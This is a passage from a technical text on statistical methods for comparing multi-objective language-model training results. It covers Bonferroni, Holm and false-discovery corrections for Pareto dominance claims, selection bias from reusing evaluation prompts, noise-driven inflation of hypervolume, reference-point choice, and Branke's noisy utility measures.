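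The result is a single yes or no. If A passes against eight baselines and fails against the ninth, we cannot claim instead that A dominates eight of the nine at the same threshold, because we would be choosing the eight after seeing the results. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) measures how much less often tests show an effect when they are corrected so that the individual results can be kept. In simulated trials with two health measures, the corrected tests showed an effect on both measures 67% to 92% as often as the uncorrected version when the measures had a correlation of 0.9, and 49% to 73% as often when the correlation was 0.09.

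Suppose we test whether A dominates at least one of nine baselines, when A is actually far more helpful than all of them but slightly less harmless than each. A dominates none of them, but noise gives it nine chances to look more harmless. If all ten models' errors are independent and equally large, the uncorrected test will wrongly find at least one case of dominance about 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction tests each baseline at 5%/9, which raises the threshold to 2.54. Within each baseline's test, the two objectives still need no correction.

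**No rival dominates A.** To show this, we need to find at least one objective for each rival on which A is better. This might be helpfulness for one rival and harmlessness for another. Two objectives give A two chances to pass against each rival, so we use the threshold of 1.96 from the two-model case. With three objectives, it would be 2.13. The number of rivals doesn't change the threshold, because A has to pass against all of them.

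Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) use a test with this structure in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. They asked whether human writing belongs on the front alongside text generated by five decoding strategies, which are ways of choosing a language model's next word. Each of 50 prompts had one human continuation and five generated ones, rated by an automatic measure and two people. Their test compares whole distributions of ratings rather than averages. Human writing passed all five comparisons at the 5% level, so they placed it on the front without correcting for the number of strategies. The result is fragile, because by their calculation it holds only if at most one of the 50 prompts came from a different source than assumed.

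**All dominance relations.** Ten candidates allow 90 statements of the form "X dominates Y", any of which could be false. Suppose the ten differ greatly in helpfulness, and each is very slightly less harmless than the next less helpful one. No model dominates another, but in 45 of the ordered pairs the first model is clearly more helpful, so noise in the harmlessness scores is enough to make it appear dominant. At the uncorrected threshold we would make 45 × 5%, or about 2.3, false claims on average. This resembles a sweep of preference settings in which harmlessness barely changes. Testing each ordered pair at 5%/90 raises the threshold to 3.26.

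Researchers often want to know only which candidates are on the Pareto front, which takes less evidence than determining which candidates dominate which. With ten candidates and two objectives each, we correct for 20 tests and use a threshold of 2.81.

### Ways to correct

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim in a set of tests. Mandujano Reyes measured it by simulating four equally good models on 400 shared questions and testing all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions. Six independent tests would have given 26.5%, but the rate was lower because pairs that share a model give correlated results. The Bonferroni correction reduced the error rate to 4.2%.

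Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The models' accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did with it. The comparison covers only one objective, but it shows well how the correction methods differ. The last three columns give the significance threshold for each comparison's p-value. We calculated the false discovery rate column from the published p-values.

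| Better model | Worse model | Difference (points) | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 | Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 5.3 | < 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.2 | Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| Mistral v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| Mistral v0.1 | Qwen1.5-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
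| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/15. It works no matter how the tests are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. After the correction, the model with the highest accuracy is significantly better than only two of the other five.

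Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against the Bonferroni threshold, then relaxes the threshold to 0.05/14 for the next smallest, 0.05/13 for the one after, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails. Like Bonferroni, it limits the family-wise error rate under any correlation, and it never finds fewer results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni when testing a list of claims. Here both methods keep three pairs. In a second analysis, Mandujano Reyes pooled the noise from all six models, and the third-smallest p-value was 0.0034, which just misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but passes Holm's threshold of 0.0038.

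To apply either method to dominance, we give each ordered pair the larger of its one-sided p-values on the objectives, which is the p-value of the min test. We then correct all 90 p-values as a single list.

A third method uses the correlations between comparisons. Lu (2019), in *Extended MinP Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, describes the general family of such tests, which ask how large the largest of all the test statistics would be by chance. For language models, we can answer this with the bootstrap:

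1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' scores for a prompt together.
2. For every ordered pair of models and every objective, recalculate the average difference, subtract the original average difference, and divide by the standard error.
3. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat several thousand times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.

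The gain is often small. For ten equally noisy models on one objective, Tukey's test, which solves the same problem exactly for normal errors, has a threshold of 3.16 instead of Bonferroni's 3.26. The gain is larger when many candidates are near copies, such as neighboring preference settings, because two near copies give almost the same result when compared with a third model.

Recording each objective's statistic separately in step 2 keeps the threshold from being too low. Dominance depends on the smaller of a pair's two statistics, but recording only that one would set the threshold for ten models that tie on everything, where false dominance is rare. That threshold would be too low for models that differ greatly in helpfulness and hardly at all in harmlessness. Resampling prompts covers only claims about particular checkpoints. For claims about training methods we would have to resample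 seeds too, and three seeds are too few for that.

Controlling the false discovery rate is a weaker goal, because it limits the expected share of false claims among those we make rather than the chance of making any false claim. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/15, then accepts the claims with the k smallest p-values. In the example it accepts all five pairs. Its guarantee depends on how the tests are correlated. A more conservative version works under any correlation by dividing the thresholds by another harmonic number, which is about 5.1 for 90 comparisons.

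A team screening hundreds of checkpoints for further evaluation can reasonably use this method, because a few bad choices waste only some computing. It is unsuitable for a paper whose main result is one particular dominance claim. If a paper makes 40 such claims and 5% are false, one of the two false claims may well be the one in the abstract.

Many papers do not correct for multiple comparisons because they use no statistical inference. Garces Arias and colleagues surveyed papers on text generation and found that the share using any statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

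### Reporting three groups

An ordinary plot puts every candidate either on the front or behind it. We can instead sort the candidates into three groups:

- **Shown to be dominated:** some rival passes the test of dominance over this candidate.
- **Shown to be on the front:** against every rival, this candidate passes on at least one objective.
- **Undecided:** neither of these.

To keep the chance of any false label at or below 5%, we can allow 2.5% for claims of dominance and 2.5% for claims that a candidate is on the front. Five candidates form 20 ordered pairs, so with two objectives a claim of dominance needs a z-score above 3.02 on both. A claim that a candidate is on the front must be corrected for five candidates and two objectives, so it needs a z-score above 2.81 on at least one objective against each rival. With ten candidates, the thresholds rise to 3.45 for dominance and 3.02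 for the front.

Suppose that every paired difference among five models has a standard error of 0.03. We can then conclude that model A dominates model B only if A leads by more than 0.091 on both objectives. A lead of more than 0.084 on either objective is enough to conclude that B does not dominate A.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Ordinary plot | Three-way report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
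| 1 | 1.02 | 0.17 | On the front | Undecided |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | On the front | Undecided |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | On the front | On the front |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.45 | Dominated | Undecided |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Dominated | Dominated |

Model 3 leads on harmlessness by at least 0.40 over Models 1 and 2 and by 0.15 over Model 4, so none of them dominates it. It leads Model 5 by 0.15 and 0.20 on the two objectives, which is enough to show that it dominates Model 5. Its helpfulness lead over Model 4 is only 0.03, so Model 4 may actually be more helpful and belong on the Pareto front.

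Whether Models 1 and 2 are each on the Pareto front is undecided only because either could dominate the other. Both are clearly more helpful than the remaining three, so at least one of them must be on the front. Reports should include conclusions like this, since a user who cares mainly about helpfulness can choose either and lose very little.

If we apply this procedure to the ten identical models from the start of the section, it will almost always label all ten undecided. Someone choosing a set of models to offer users should usually keep the undecided candidates, and someone who can do more scoring can focus it on them.

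Another way to make the groups is to put a confidence interval around each model's score on each objective, so that each model's intervals form a box. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) discards a candidate when the worst corner of a rival's box dominates the best corner of its own. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) also uses boxes, to compare control strategies in simulated systems, and adjusts them so that all are correct at once with a chosen probability.

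Boxes suit their problem because each strategy has its own simulation runs. They are wasteful when all the models answer the same prompts, because they ignore the pairing. Suppose ten models answer 2,000 prompts, individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, and any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Two boxes separate on an objective only when the mean scores differ by more than 0.135, while the threshold for the paired test is 0.077.

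D'Argenio and colleagues add a caution that applies to either method. A sample of strategies can show that a trade-off is achievable, but it cannot show that nothing better exists, because the best strategy may not be in the sample. Likewise, "on the front" means only that no other candidate in this comparison dominates the model.

### Choosing and reporting on the same data

All these thresholds assume that researchers fixed the list of candidates before seeing the scores, but often they did not. For example, they may save ten checkpoints from a training run and report the one that scores highest on the test prompts. If the ten are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or 0.034 points when the standard error is 0.022.

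The bias also affects comparisons. If the researchers test this winner against a single baseline that is exactly as good, using the usual threshold of 1.645, they will find a significant improvement about 25% of the time instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to 2.58, to correct for ten checkpoints, brings that rate down to 5% or less, but the winner's reported score is still too high.

Choosing preference settings causes the same problem. Reporting only the settings on the observed front, rather than all eleven in a sweep, introduces selection because a setting with lucky scores is more likely to be on the front. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes the problem theoretically. With enough data, every truly optimal solution has a close counterpart among those that look optimal, but a solution that looks optimal may be close to a truly optimal one on some objectives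 and not on others.

In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) show the effect with simpler models. They tried up to 500 random settings of a random forest, a standard classifier, on a credit-risk dataset. The objectives were precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged). They chose the front on a validation set, then scored the chosen settings on a separate test set, where some turned out to be dominated.

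| Settings tried | Hypervolume on validation data | Pessimistic hypervolume on test data | Optimistic hypervolume on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |

The optimistic figure leaves out the chosen settings that turn out to be dominated on the test data. The pessimistic figure assumes that users end up with those dominated settings. Going from 200 to 500 settings improved the validation result but lowered the pessimistic one. The longer search gave more settings a chance to score well by luck, and anyone looking only at the validation data would have seen steady progress. The experiment used one small dataset and one sequence of random settings, so the exact sizes mean little for language models, but the mechanism is the same.

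The remedy is to choose on one set of prompts and report on another:

1. Choose the checkpoints and preference settings using the first set.
2. Write down the list.
3. Generate and score new responses to the second set, and report every candidate on the list, including any that now look dominated.

Feurer and colleagues warn against choosing the front again on the second set. Doing so leaves out candidates that do poorly there, even though a user who relied on the first set might have picked one of them. It also rewards a method for submitting as many candidates as possible and selecting among them on the test data. Once the list of candidates is fixed, the second set can still be used to test dominance, with thresholds that depend only on the list's length.

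If only 2,000 prompts are available, using half of them to choose candidates raises the standard error of the reported scores from 0.022 to 0.032. This loss of precision matters, but prompts are usually cheap compared with training, so collecting more is better.

Researchers should also choose the statistical test in advance. Lu shows that even with two hypotheses, running two competing tests at the 5% level and reporting the smaller p-value can produce a false-claim rate of about 21%. Running both the strict test and the margin test from the last section and reporting whichever passes carries a similar risk, unless the report discloses that both were run.

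Fresh prompts remove only the luck that came from the first set of prompts and responses, so the second set also needs scorers that played no part in choosing the candidate. If the researchers kept the best of five seeds, they still have to report all five when they make a claim about the training method.

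## Computing and comparing hypervolume from noisy scores

Hypervolume calculated from noisy scores is usually too high, even if every score is correct on average. By contrast, errors in the average score of a candidate chosen in advance cancel out over many repetitions of the experiment.

### Why noise inflates hypervolume

If a model has true scores (1, 1) and the reference point is (0, 0), the true hypervolume is 1. If noise then adds or subtracts 0.2 on each objective, independently and with equal probability, the measured hypervolume is 1.44, 0.96, 0.96 or 0.64, which average exactly 1.

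Now suppose a method offers two identical models with these true scores. The true hypervolume is still 1, because the two squares coincide. The measured rectangles usually don't coincide, so their union is larger than either. Its area is the sum of the two areas, which average 1 each, minus the overlap. The overlap extends only to the lower of the two measured scores on each objective. That lower score is 0.8 three times out of four and 1.2 otherwise, so it averages 0.9. The expected hypervolume is therefore

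1 + 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.19

The same inflation can occur with any set of candidates. To see why, we return to P = (1, 4), Q = (3, 3) and R = (4, 1), whose hypervolume is 11, and change only Q's helpfulness.

| Q's helpfulness | Hypervolume gained per extra point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | P's rectangle already covers Q's |
| 1 to 4 | 2 | Q is 2 points higher than R, the only other candidate that reaches this far |
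| Above 4 | 3 | No other candidate reaches this far |

The gain per point never falls as Q improves, because fewer candidates overlap with the area it adds. A function whose slope never falls is convex. If noise moves Q's helpfulness up or down by 2, the hypervolume is 16 or 7, which average to 11.5, more than the true 11. With three or more objectives, the slope is the size of a cross-section instead of a height, but it still never falls.

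For a convex function, zero-mean noise in the input can raise the average output but never lower it (Jensen's inequality). The proof for a whole set of candidates applies this to one score at a time:

1. Hold every score fixed except one. Hypervolume is convex in that score, so adding noise to it cannot lower the expected hypervolume.
2. Add noise to a second score. The errors are independent, so the second error still averages zero whatever the first one was, and the same argument applies.
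3. Continue until every score of every candidate is noisy.

Noise often leaves the average hypervolume unchanged. With errors of ±0.2, Q's helpfulness stays between 2.8 and 3.2, where hypervolume changes linearly with helpfulness, so the average remains exactly 11. Trappler (2026), in *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties*, proves that with two objectives, the expected hypervolume equals the true one if the errors are uncorrelated and no candidate ever appears to dominate another. The bias comes from candidates that are close enough for noise to change their order. Such candidates are common in a fine sweep of preference settings, and a method that ignores its preference weights produces only such candidates.

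### The advantage of more settings and noisier scores

The next table gives the expected hypervolume for different numbers of identical models with true scores (1, 1).

| Identical models | Noise of ±0.1 | Noise of ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| 11 | 1.21 | 1.43 |

If both had noise of ±0.2, a method with eleven settings would have a hypervolume about 11% higher than an equally good method with three. Using four times as many prompts halves the noise, so a team that did this for its eleven models would report 1.21 instead of 1.43 and appear to have the worse method.

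These errors are much larger than those in a typical experiment. For two identical models with independent, normally distributed errors, the lower of two scores is below the true mean by 0.56 standard errors on average. With 2,000 prompts and a standard error of 0.022, the expected hypervolume is 1.025, an inflation of 2.5%. Many published improvements are also only a few percent. Errors that all the models share, such as those from an unusually hard set of prompts, don't inflate the hypervolume in this way.

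Researchers can check for this bias by splitting the prompts into random halves and comparing the average hypervolume of the halves with the hypervolume on all the prompts. In the example, the halves would average 1.035, which is 0.010 higher than the full set. If the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, as it does for near-identical models, dividing this difference by 0.41 gives the bias of about 0.025. A single split gives a noisy estimate, so averaging over many is better.

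Another check is to score the same candidates again. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) first calculates a "predicted" hypervolume from the noisy scores used in its search, then evaluates each solution 30 times and calculates an "effective" hypervolume from the average scores. For language models, we would generate and score new responses to new prompts. The second hypervolume is still somewhat inflated by its own noise, but not by the lucky scores that led researchers to choose those candidates.

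*Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) proves that, when every objective runs from 0 to 1, the error in hypervolume is at most the sum of the errors in all the scores. For eleven models with two scores each and errors of at most 0.01, this bound is 0.22, which is too loose to be useful. We can get a much tighter bound when the same error limit holds for every score at once. Raising every score by 0.01 adds a strip at most 0.01 wide along each axis, so two-objective hypervolume can change by only about 0.02, however many models there are.

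### When the errors are correlated

The proof requires independent errors, but one response often affects several scores. For a single candidate with two objectives, Trappler shows that

expected hypervolume = true hypervolume + Cov(error₁, error₂)

If the errors in our first example are always opposite, the model scores either (1.2, 0.8) or (0.8, 1.2). Both have hypervolume 0.96, so noise now lowers the result. If the errors are always equal, the average is 1.04.

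For several candidates that never appear to dominate one another, Trappler's formula adds the covariance between each candidate's helpfulness and harmlessness errors. For each pair of neighbors on the front, it subtracts the covariance between the less helpful candidate's helpfulness error and the more helpful candidate's harmlessness error. If each candidate's two errors are ±0.2 with opposite signs, and errors are independent between candidates, the covariances between neighbors are zero. P, Q and R then have an expected hypervolume of 11 − 3 × 0.04 = 10.88.

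The bias can remain upward even when the errors are negatively correlated. Two identical models at (1, 1) with opposite errors still have an expected hypervolume of 1.12, compared with 1.19 when the errors are independent. In realistic experiments, the covariance usually has the smaller effect because it depends on the square of the standard error. With a standard error of 0.022 and a correlation of −0.65, the covariance is −0.0003 per candidate, while one pair of identical models adds 0.025. We should therefore expect a downward bias mainly when the candidates are far apart, and it will usually be tiny.

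With three objectives, the formula for a single candidate multiplies the covariance of each pair of errors by the candidate's height above the reference point on the remaining objective. It also adds a term for the expected product of all three errors.

### What the reference point changes

The first section gave an example in which lowering the reference point reversed a ranking. We can now calculate when this happens. For two objectives, lowering the reference point by t on each adds

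t × (best helpfulness + best harmlessness) + t²

to a method's hypervolume, where we measure both best scores from the old reference point. The two best scores can belong to different candidates. As t grows, the comparison therefore depends more and more on the two extreme candidates and less on the compromises between them. P, Q and R started 1.25 behind their rival at (3.5, 3.5), but their best scores add up to 8 instead of 7. They gain t on the rival and overtake it once t exceeds 1.25.

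This is a particular problem when researchers set the reference point to the worst observed score on each objective. Suppose method A has models that score (4, 5) and (5, 4), and method B has models that score (2, 6) and (6, 2). We then add a poor baseline, C, whose only model scores (−3, −3).

| Methods in the comparison | Reference point | A's hypervolume | B's hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
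| A, B and C | (−3, −3) | 63 | 65 |

Without C, B's hypervolume is zero because each of its models has the worst score on one objective. Adding C puts B ahead of A, although A and B are unchanged and C is worse than both. Lee and colleagues avoid the zero by subtracting a tenth of the range from the worst scores, but adding C still reverses the order. A leads by 10.56 to 3.36 without C and trails by 78.21 to 82.01 with it.

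Noise makes the problem worse because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, and to fall further as researchers add settings. One checkpoint that scores low by chance can then change the hypervolume of every method in the paper.

The margin of a tenth has some support in theory. *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang, 2022) describes a result that on a straight two-objective front, k evenly spaced points that include both ends have the largest hypervolume if the reference point lies at least 1/(k − 1) of the front's range beyond its worst values. With eleven settings, this is a tenth. But the range has to be that of the front, and a poor baseline can make the observed range much larger. *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization* (Auger, Bader and colleagues) shows that for some curved fronts, no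 finite reference point makes the set with the largest hypervolume include the ends.

Accuracy has a natural lower limit of zero, so *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses zero as the reference point for datasets on which every objective is an accuracy. On another dataset, one objective is a prediction loss with no fixed worst value, so the reference point uses 0.5, which is close to the largest loss in the experiment. Reward-model scores usually have no natural limit either. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) takes its reference point from values stored with the benchmark, so adding a method cannot change it. Researchers without such a benchmark could score the untuned starting model on separate prompts and subtract a margin fixed in advance.

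### One result at three reference points

*APEX* shows how much the size of an improvement can depend on this choice. It tunes an image generator for legible text, human preference, image quality and aesthetic appeal. The main comparison sets its method against training with fixed, equal weights and against models trained for one objective alone. Hypervolume appears in three settings:

- The main results use one final checkpoint per method, with the scores of the untuned model as the reference point. APEX has 10.9 times the hypervolume of fixed weights.
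- The analysis of training uses ten checkpoints per method and a lower reference point, based on performance early in training. The ratio is 3.2.
- The ablation study, which removes parts of the method, uses the same lower reference point but takes its scores from training batches. Removing a part lowers hypervolume by 10% to 15%.

The first two ratios also differ because they use different checkpoints. To isolate the effect of the reference point, we can recalculate the hypervolume of the final checkpoints from their published scores. We added the third reference point below, which is zero for every objective.

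| Model | Untuned model as reference | Early training as reference | Zero as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | 0.0000449 | 0.00089 | 0.385 |
| Fixed weights | 0.0000041 | 0.00038 | 0.358 |
| Human preference only | 0.0000111 | 0.00066 | 0.312 |
| Legible text only | 0 | 0.00019 | 0.343 |
| APEX divided by fixed weights | 10.9 | 2.3 | 1.08 |

APEX comes first at every reference point, but its hypervolume ranges from 1.08 to 10.9 times that of fixed weights. The model trained only for human preference is ahead of fixed weights at the first two reference points and behind at the third. The paper says it uses the untuned model because this makes gains from training easy to interpret. That is reasonable, but 10.9 times the hypervolume does not mean APEX is 10.9 times as good.

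Noise also has a larger effect on hypervolume when the reference point is close to the scores. With the untuned model as the reference, the fixed-weights model's aesthetic score is 0.12 points above the reference point, so an error of 0.05 in that difference would change the fixed-weights model's hypervolume by 42%. With early training as the reference, the same error would change it by 10%. The model trained only for legible text has a hypervolume of zero in the main results because it scored slightly below the untuned model on image quality (4.06 against 4.07) and aesthetic appeal (5.32 against 5.39).

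Each training result comes from a single run, so there is no estimate of seed variation for either the elevenfold lead or the differences of 10% to 15%. The paper also states that hypervolume "quantifies this Pareto dominance", but fixed weights scored higher than APEX on legible text (0.88 against 0.83), so APEX does not dominate them.

### Rescaling the rewards

If we multiply one objective's scores and its reference-point coordinate by ten, every hypervolume becomes ten times larger, but their ratios and rankings stay the same. Adding a constant to the scores has no effect if we also add it to the coordinate; otherwise, it is equivalent to moving the reference point.

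Many studies rescale each objective so that the lowest observed score is 0 and the highest is 1, then use (0, 0) as the reference point. This point is still the worst observed score on each objective, even though its rescaled coordinates are always (0, 0). *Learning Where to Steer* rescales with the benchmark's stored limits instead, so its reference point does not depend on the observed scores.

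Nonlinear rescaling can change rankings even with a fixed reference point. Suppose one model always scores (1, 4) and another always scores (2, 1.9). With reference point (0, 0), their hypervolumes are 4 and 3.8. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each score into the probability of beating a response that scores 0, so the same reference point becomes (0.5, 0.5). The hypervolumes are then 0.11 and 0.14, which puts the second model ahead. The ranking changes because a very high reward adds little to a probability that is already close to 1. Researchers should therefore decide before the comparison whether they care about raw rewards or win rates.

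### Comparing two methods

To compare two training methods by hypervolume, we can use the following procedure:

1. Fix the reference point, the scale of each objective and the list of preference settings before scoring any candidates.
2. Use the same number of settings, prompts and responses per prompt for both methods.
3. Train each method with several seeds, matching the seeds between methods where possible.
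4. Calculate one hypervolume per method for each seed, using every setting from that run.
5. Subtract B's hypervolume from A's within each matched pair and test whether the average difference is zero.

Comparing equal numbers of candidates matters even without noise, because adding any non-dominated candidate raises the hypervolume. In one of Ishibuchi and colleagues' experiments, an optimization algorithm achieved the highest average hypervolume when it kept 5,985 solutions, while some rivals kept only 210. It still came first when they selected 210 solutions from each larger set, adding at each step the one that raised hypervolume most. For language models, using the same list of preference weights for both methods is simpler. If the lists have to differ in length, we should select the subset on one set of prompts and calculate its hypervolume on another, because selecting on noisy scores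 favors candidates whose scores are high by chance.

Suppose five matched seeds give these hypervolumes:

| Seed | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

The differences average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.255, so the standard error is 0.114. With a multiplier of 2.78 for five seeds, the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.72, and we can conclude that A's expected hypervolume is higher on these prompts.

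This test assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed. A sign-flip test avoids that assumption by reversing the signs of the differences in every possible way and counting how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. But five differences have only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, even when A wins every time. The sign-flip test needs at least six matched seeds to reach the 5% level.

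Papers on multi-objective optimization often compare hypervolumes without a significance test. *Learning Where to Steer* runs five seeds, compares the average hypervolumes on each task, and counts a difference below 0.0005 as a tie without testing significance. *RaMMOBO* (2026), which studies a method for choosing which points to evaluate, plots the mean over seeds with a band of one standard error. Neither a fixed tie threshold nor a separate band for each method can replace a confidence interval for the difference in hypervolume.

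If every seed uses the same prompts, the interval also leaves out variation due to the choice of prompts. Bootstrapping the prompts can include this variation.

Calculating hypervolume exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives. *HypE* (Bader and Zitzler, 2008) approximates it by Monte Carlo simulation, placing random points in a box and counting how many the candidates dominate. This adds another source of noise. If the candidates dominate half the box, 10,000 points give a standard error of 1% of the hypervolume. Using the same random points for both methods makes the estimated difference between them more precise. With eleven settings and two or three objectives, the exact calculation is quick, so there is no reason to approximate.

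### Averaging over seeds before or after

We can combine seeds by averaging each setting's scores over the seeds and calculating one hypervolume, or by calculating a hypervolume for each seed and averaging the hypervolumes. Suppose a method has one setting, and two training runs produce models whose true scores are (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2).

| Calculation | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Hypervolume of each run, then average | 0.96 |
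| Average the scores, then hypervolume | 1.00 |
| Put both models in one set | 1.28 |

Someone who trains one model with this method can expect a hypervolume of 0.96. The figure of 1.00 is the hypervolume of a model at (1, 1), which no run produced. The figure of 1.28 is correct for someone who trains two models and keeps both, but then a rival method should also get two runs.

When the claim is about what a training run will produce, we should calculate hypervolume separately for each seed and then average the results. Before calculating it, we should average each checkpoint's scores over prompts and repeated responses, because that variation is measurement error.

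The distinction also determines whether the 1.19 in our first example is biased. If the two checkpoints are identical and only noisy scoring makes them look different, the true hypervolume is 1.00. If the ±0.2 variation comes from training, the two checkpoints in each run do differ, and 1.19 is the correct expected hypervolume. Trappler treats uncertainty in the objectives as real variation and searches for the set of candidates with the highest expected hypervolume.

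Averaging the scores first is still useful for plotting a typical front or examining how the weights change the expected scores. The resulting hypervolume needs the label "hypervolume of average scores", because it can be higher or lower than the average of the hypervolumes from individual runs.

### Measuring what users would get

Many optimization studies avoid measurement noise by calculating hypervolume from the true objective values. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) and *RaMMOBO* both do this, which is possible because their test problems have noiseless values. Branke objects that this calculation leaves out error by selection, in which users pick the wrong candidate based on the estimated scores. The calculation also doesn't reward an algorithm for estimating the scores more accurately.

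Branke modifies two existing measures to include this error. The first, R2, averages the value of the best candidate over many possible users. If user i values a candidate with score vector v at U(v, λᵢ), where λᵢ holds that user's weights, then with higher values better

R2 = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ U(tⱼ, λᵢ)

Here m is the number of users and tⱼ is candidate j's true score vector. When the utility is a weighted sum of the scores, *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the same quantity "expected utility". Branke's noisy version is

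nR2 = (1/m) × Σᵢ U(tⱼ₍ᵢ₎, λᵢ), where j(i) is the candidate with the highest U(eⱼ, λᵢ)

and eⱼ is the estimated score vector. Each user chooses by the estimates but receives the true value. The next table applies this to P, Q and R when both of Q's estimated scores are 0.2 too high.

| Weight on helpfulness | Best possible value | Choice from estimates | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
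| 0.1 | 3.7 (P) | P | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 (P) | Q | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 (Q) | Q | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 (R) | Q | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 (R) | R | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Average | 3.32 | | 3.40 | 3.28 |

The error makes the set look better, at 3.40 instead of 3.32, while the value that users receive falls to 3.28.

The second measure, inverted generational distance plus (IGD+), starts from a list of target points on the true front. It finds how far the nearest candidate falls short of each target, counting only objectives on which the candidate is worse. In Branke's version, nIGD+, each target stands for a user who picks the candidate with the closest estimated scores:

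nIGD+ = Σᵢ √[ Σₖ max(aᵢₖ − tⱼ₍ᵢ₎ₖ, 0)² ]

Here aᵢ is target i, k runs over the objectives, and j(i) is the candidate whose estimated scores are closest to aᵢ. Lower values are better. Some studies divide by the number of targets. IGD+ needs no reference point, but it can depend on the choice of targets in a similar way. In *RaMMOBO*, the targets come from the combined front of all methods and runs, so adding a method can change every IGD+ value.

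Branke tested the measures on one set of solutions by adding uniform noise between −η and η to each objective. The test minimizes its objectives, so lower is better in every column. R2c and nR2c use Chebyshev utility, which scores a solution by its worst weighted objective rather than by a weighted sum.

| η | R2 | nR2 | R2c | nR2c | IGD+ | nIGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 | 1.108 | 1.115 | 6.42 | 6.44 |
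| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 | 1.056 | 1.169 | 6.11 | 6.87 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 | 0.972 | 1.228 | 5.52 | 8.17 |
| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 | 0.837 | 1.334 | 4.23 | 8.32 |

As the noise increased, the standard measures calculated from noisy scores appeared to improve, with R2 falling by 45% and IGD+ by 34%. The new measures became worse, as they should. The loss was 3.5% for users with linear utilities and 20% for those with Chebyshev utilities. The table demonstrates the problem for a single set of solutions, so it cannot show how large the problem usually is.

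Another limitation of linear utilities, which Branke notes, is that they give no credit to candidates in a dent in the front. The candidate T = (2, 3.1) from the first section is on the true front with P, Q and R, but no user with a linear utility would choose it, because P or Q always has a higher weighted sum. Branke leaves for future work a version of hypervolume that includes users' choices.

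### Estimating nR2 without true scores

Both of Branke's measures require true scores, which we never have for language models. For linear utilities, however, we can estimate nR2 by splitting the prompts:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves.
2. For each set of weights, choose the candidate with the highest weighted score on the first half.
3. Calculate that candidate's weighted score on the second half, and average over all the sets of weights.
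4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

This works because we didn't use the second half to choose the candidate, so its errors average zero whichever candidate we chose. A weighted sum of unbiased scores is also unbiased. For example, take our two identical models at (1, 1), with noise of ±0.2, and a user who gives both objectives equal weight. The winner's value averages 1.075 if we score it on the same half we used to choose it, and the correct 1.00 if we score it on the other half.

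The estimate describes users who choose using half the data, so it slightly overstates the harm from noise for those who use all of it. We can reduce this overstatement by dividing the prompts into ten parts, choosing on nine and scoring on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been used once for scoring.

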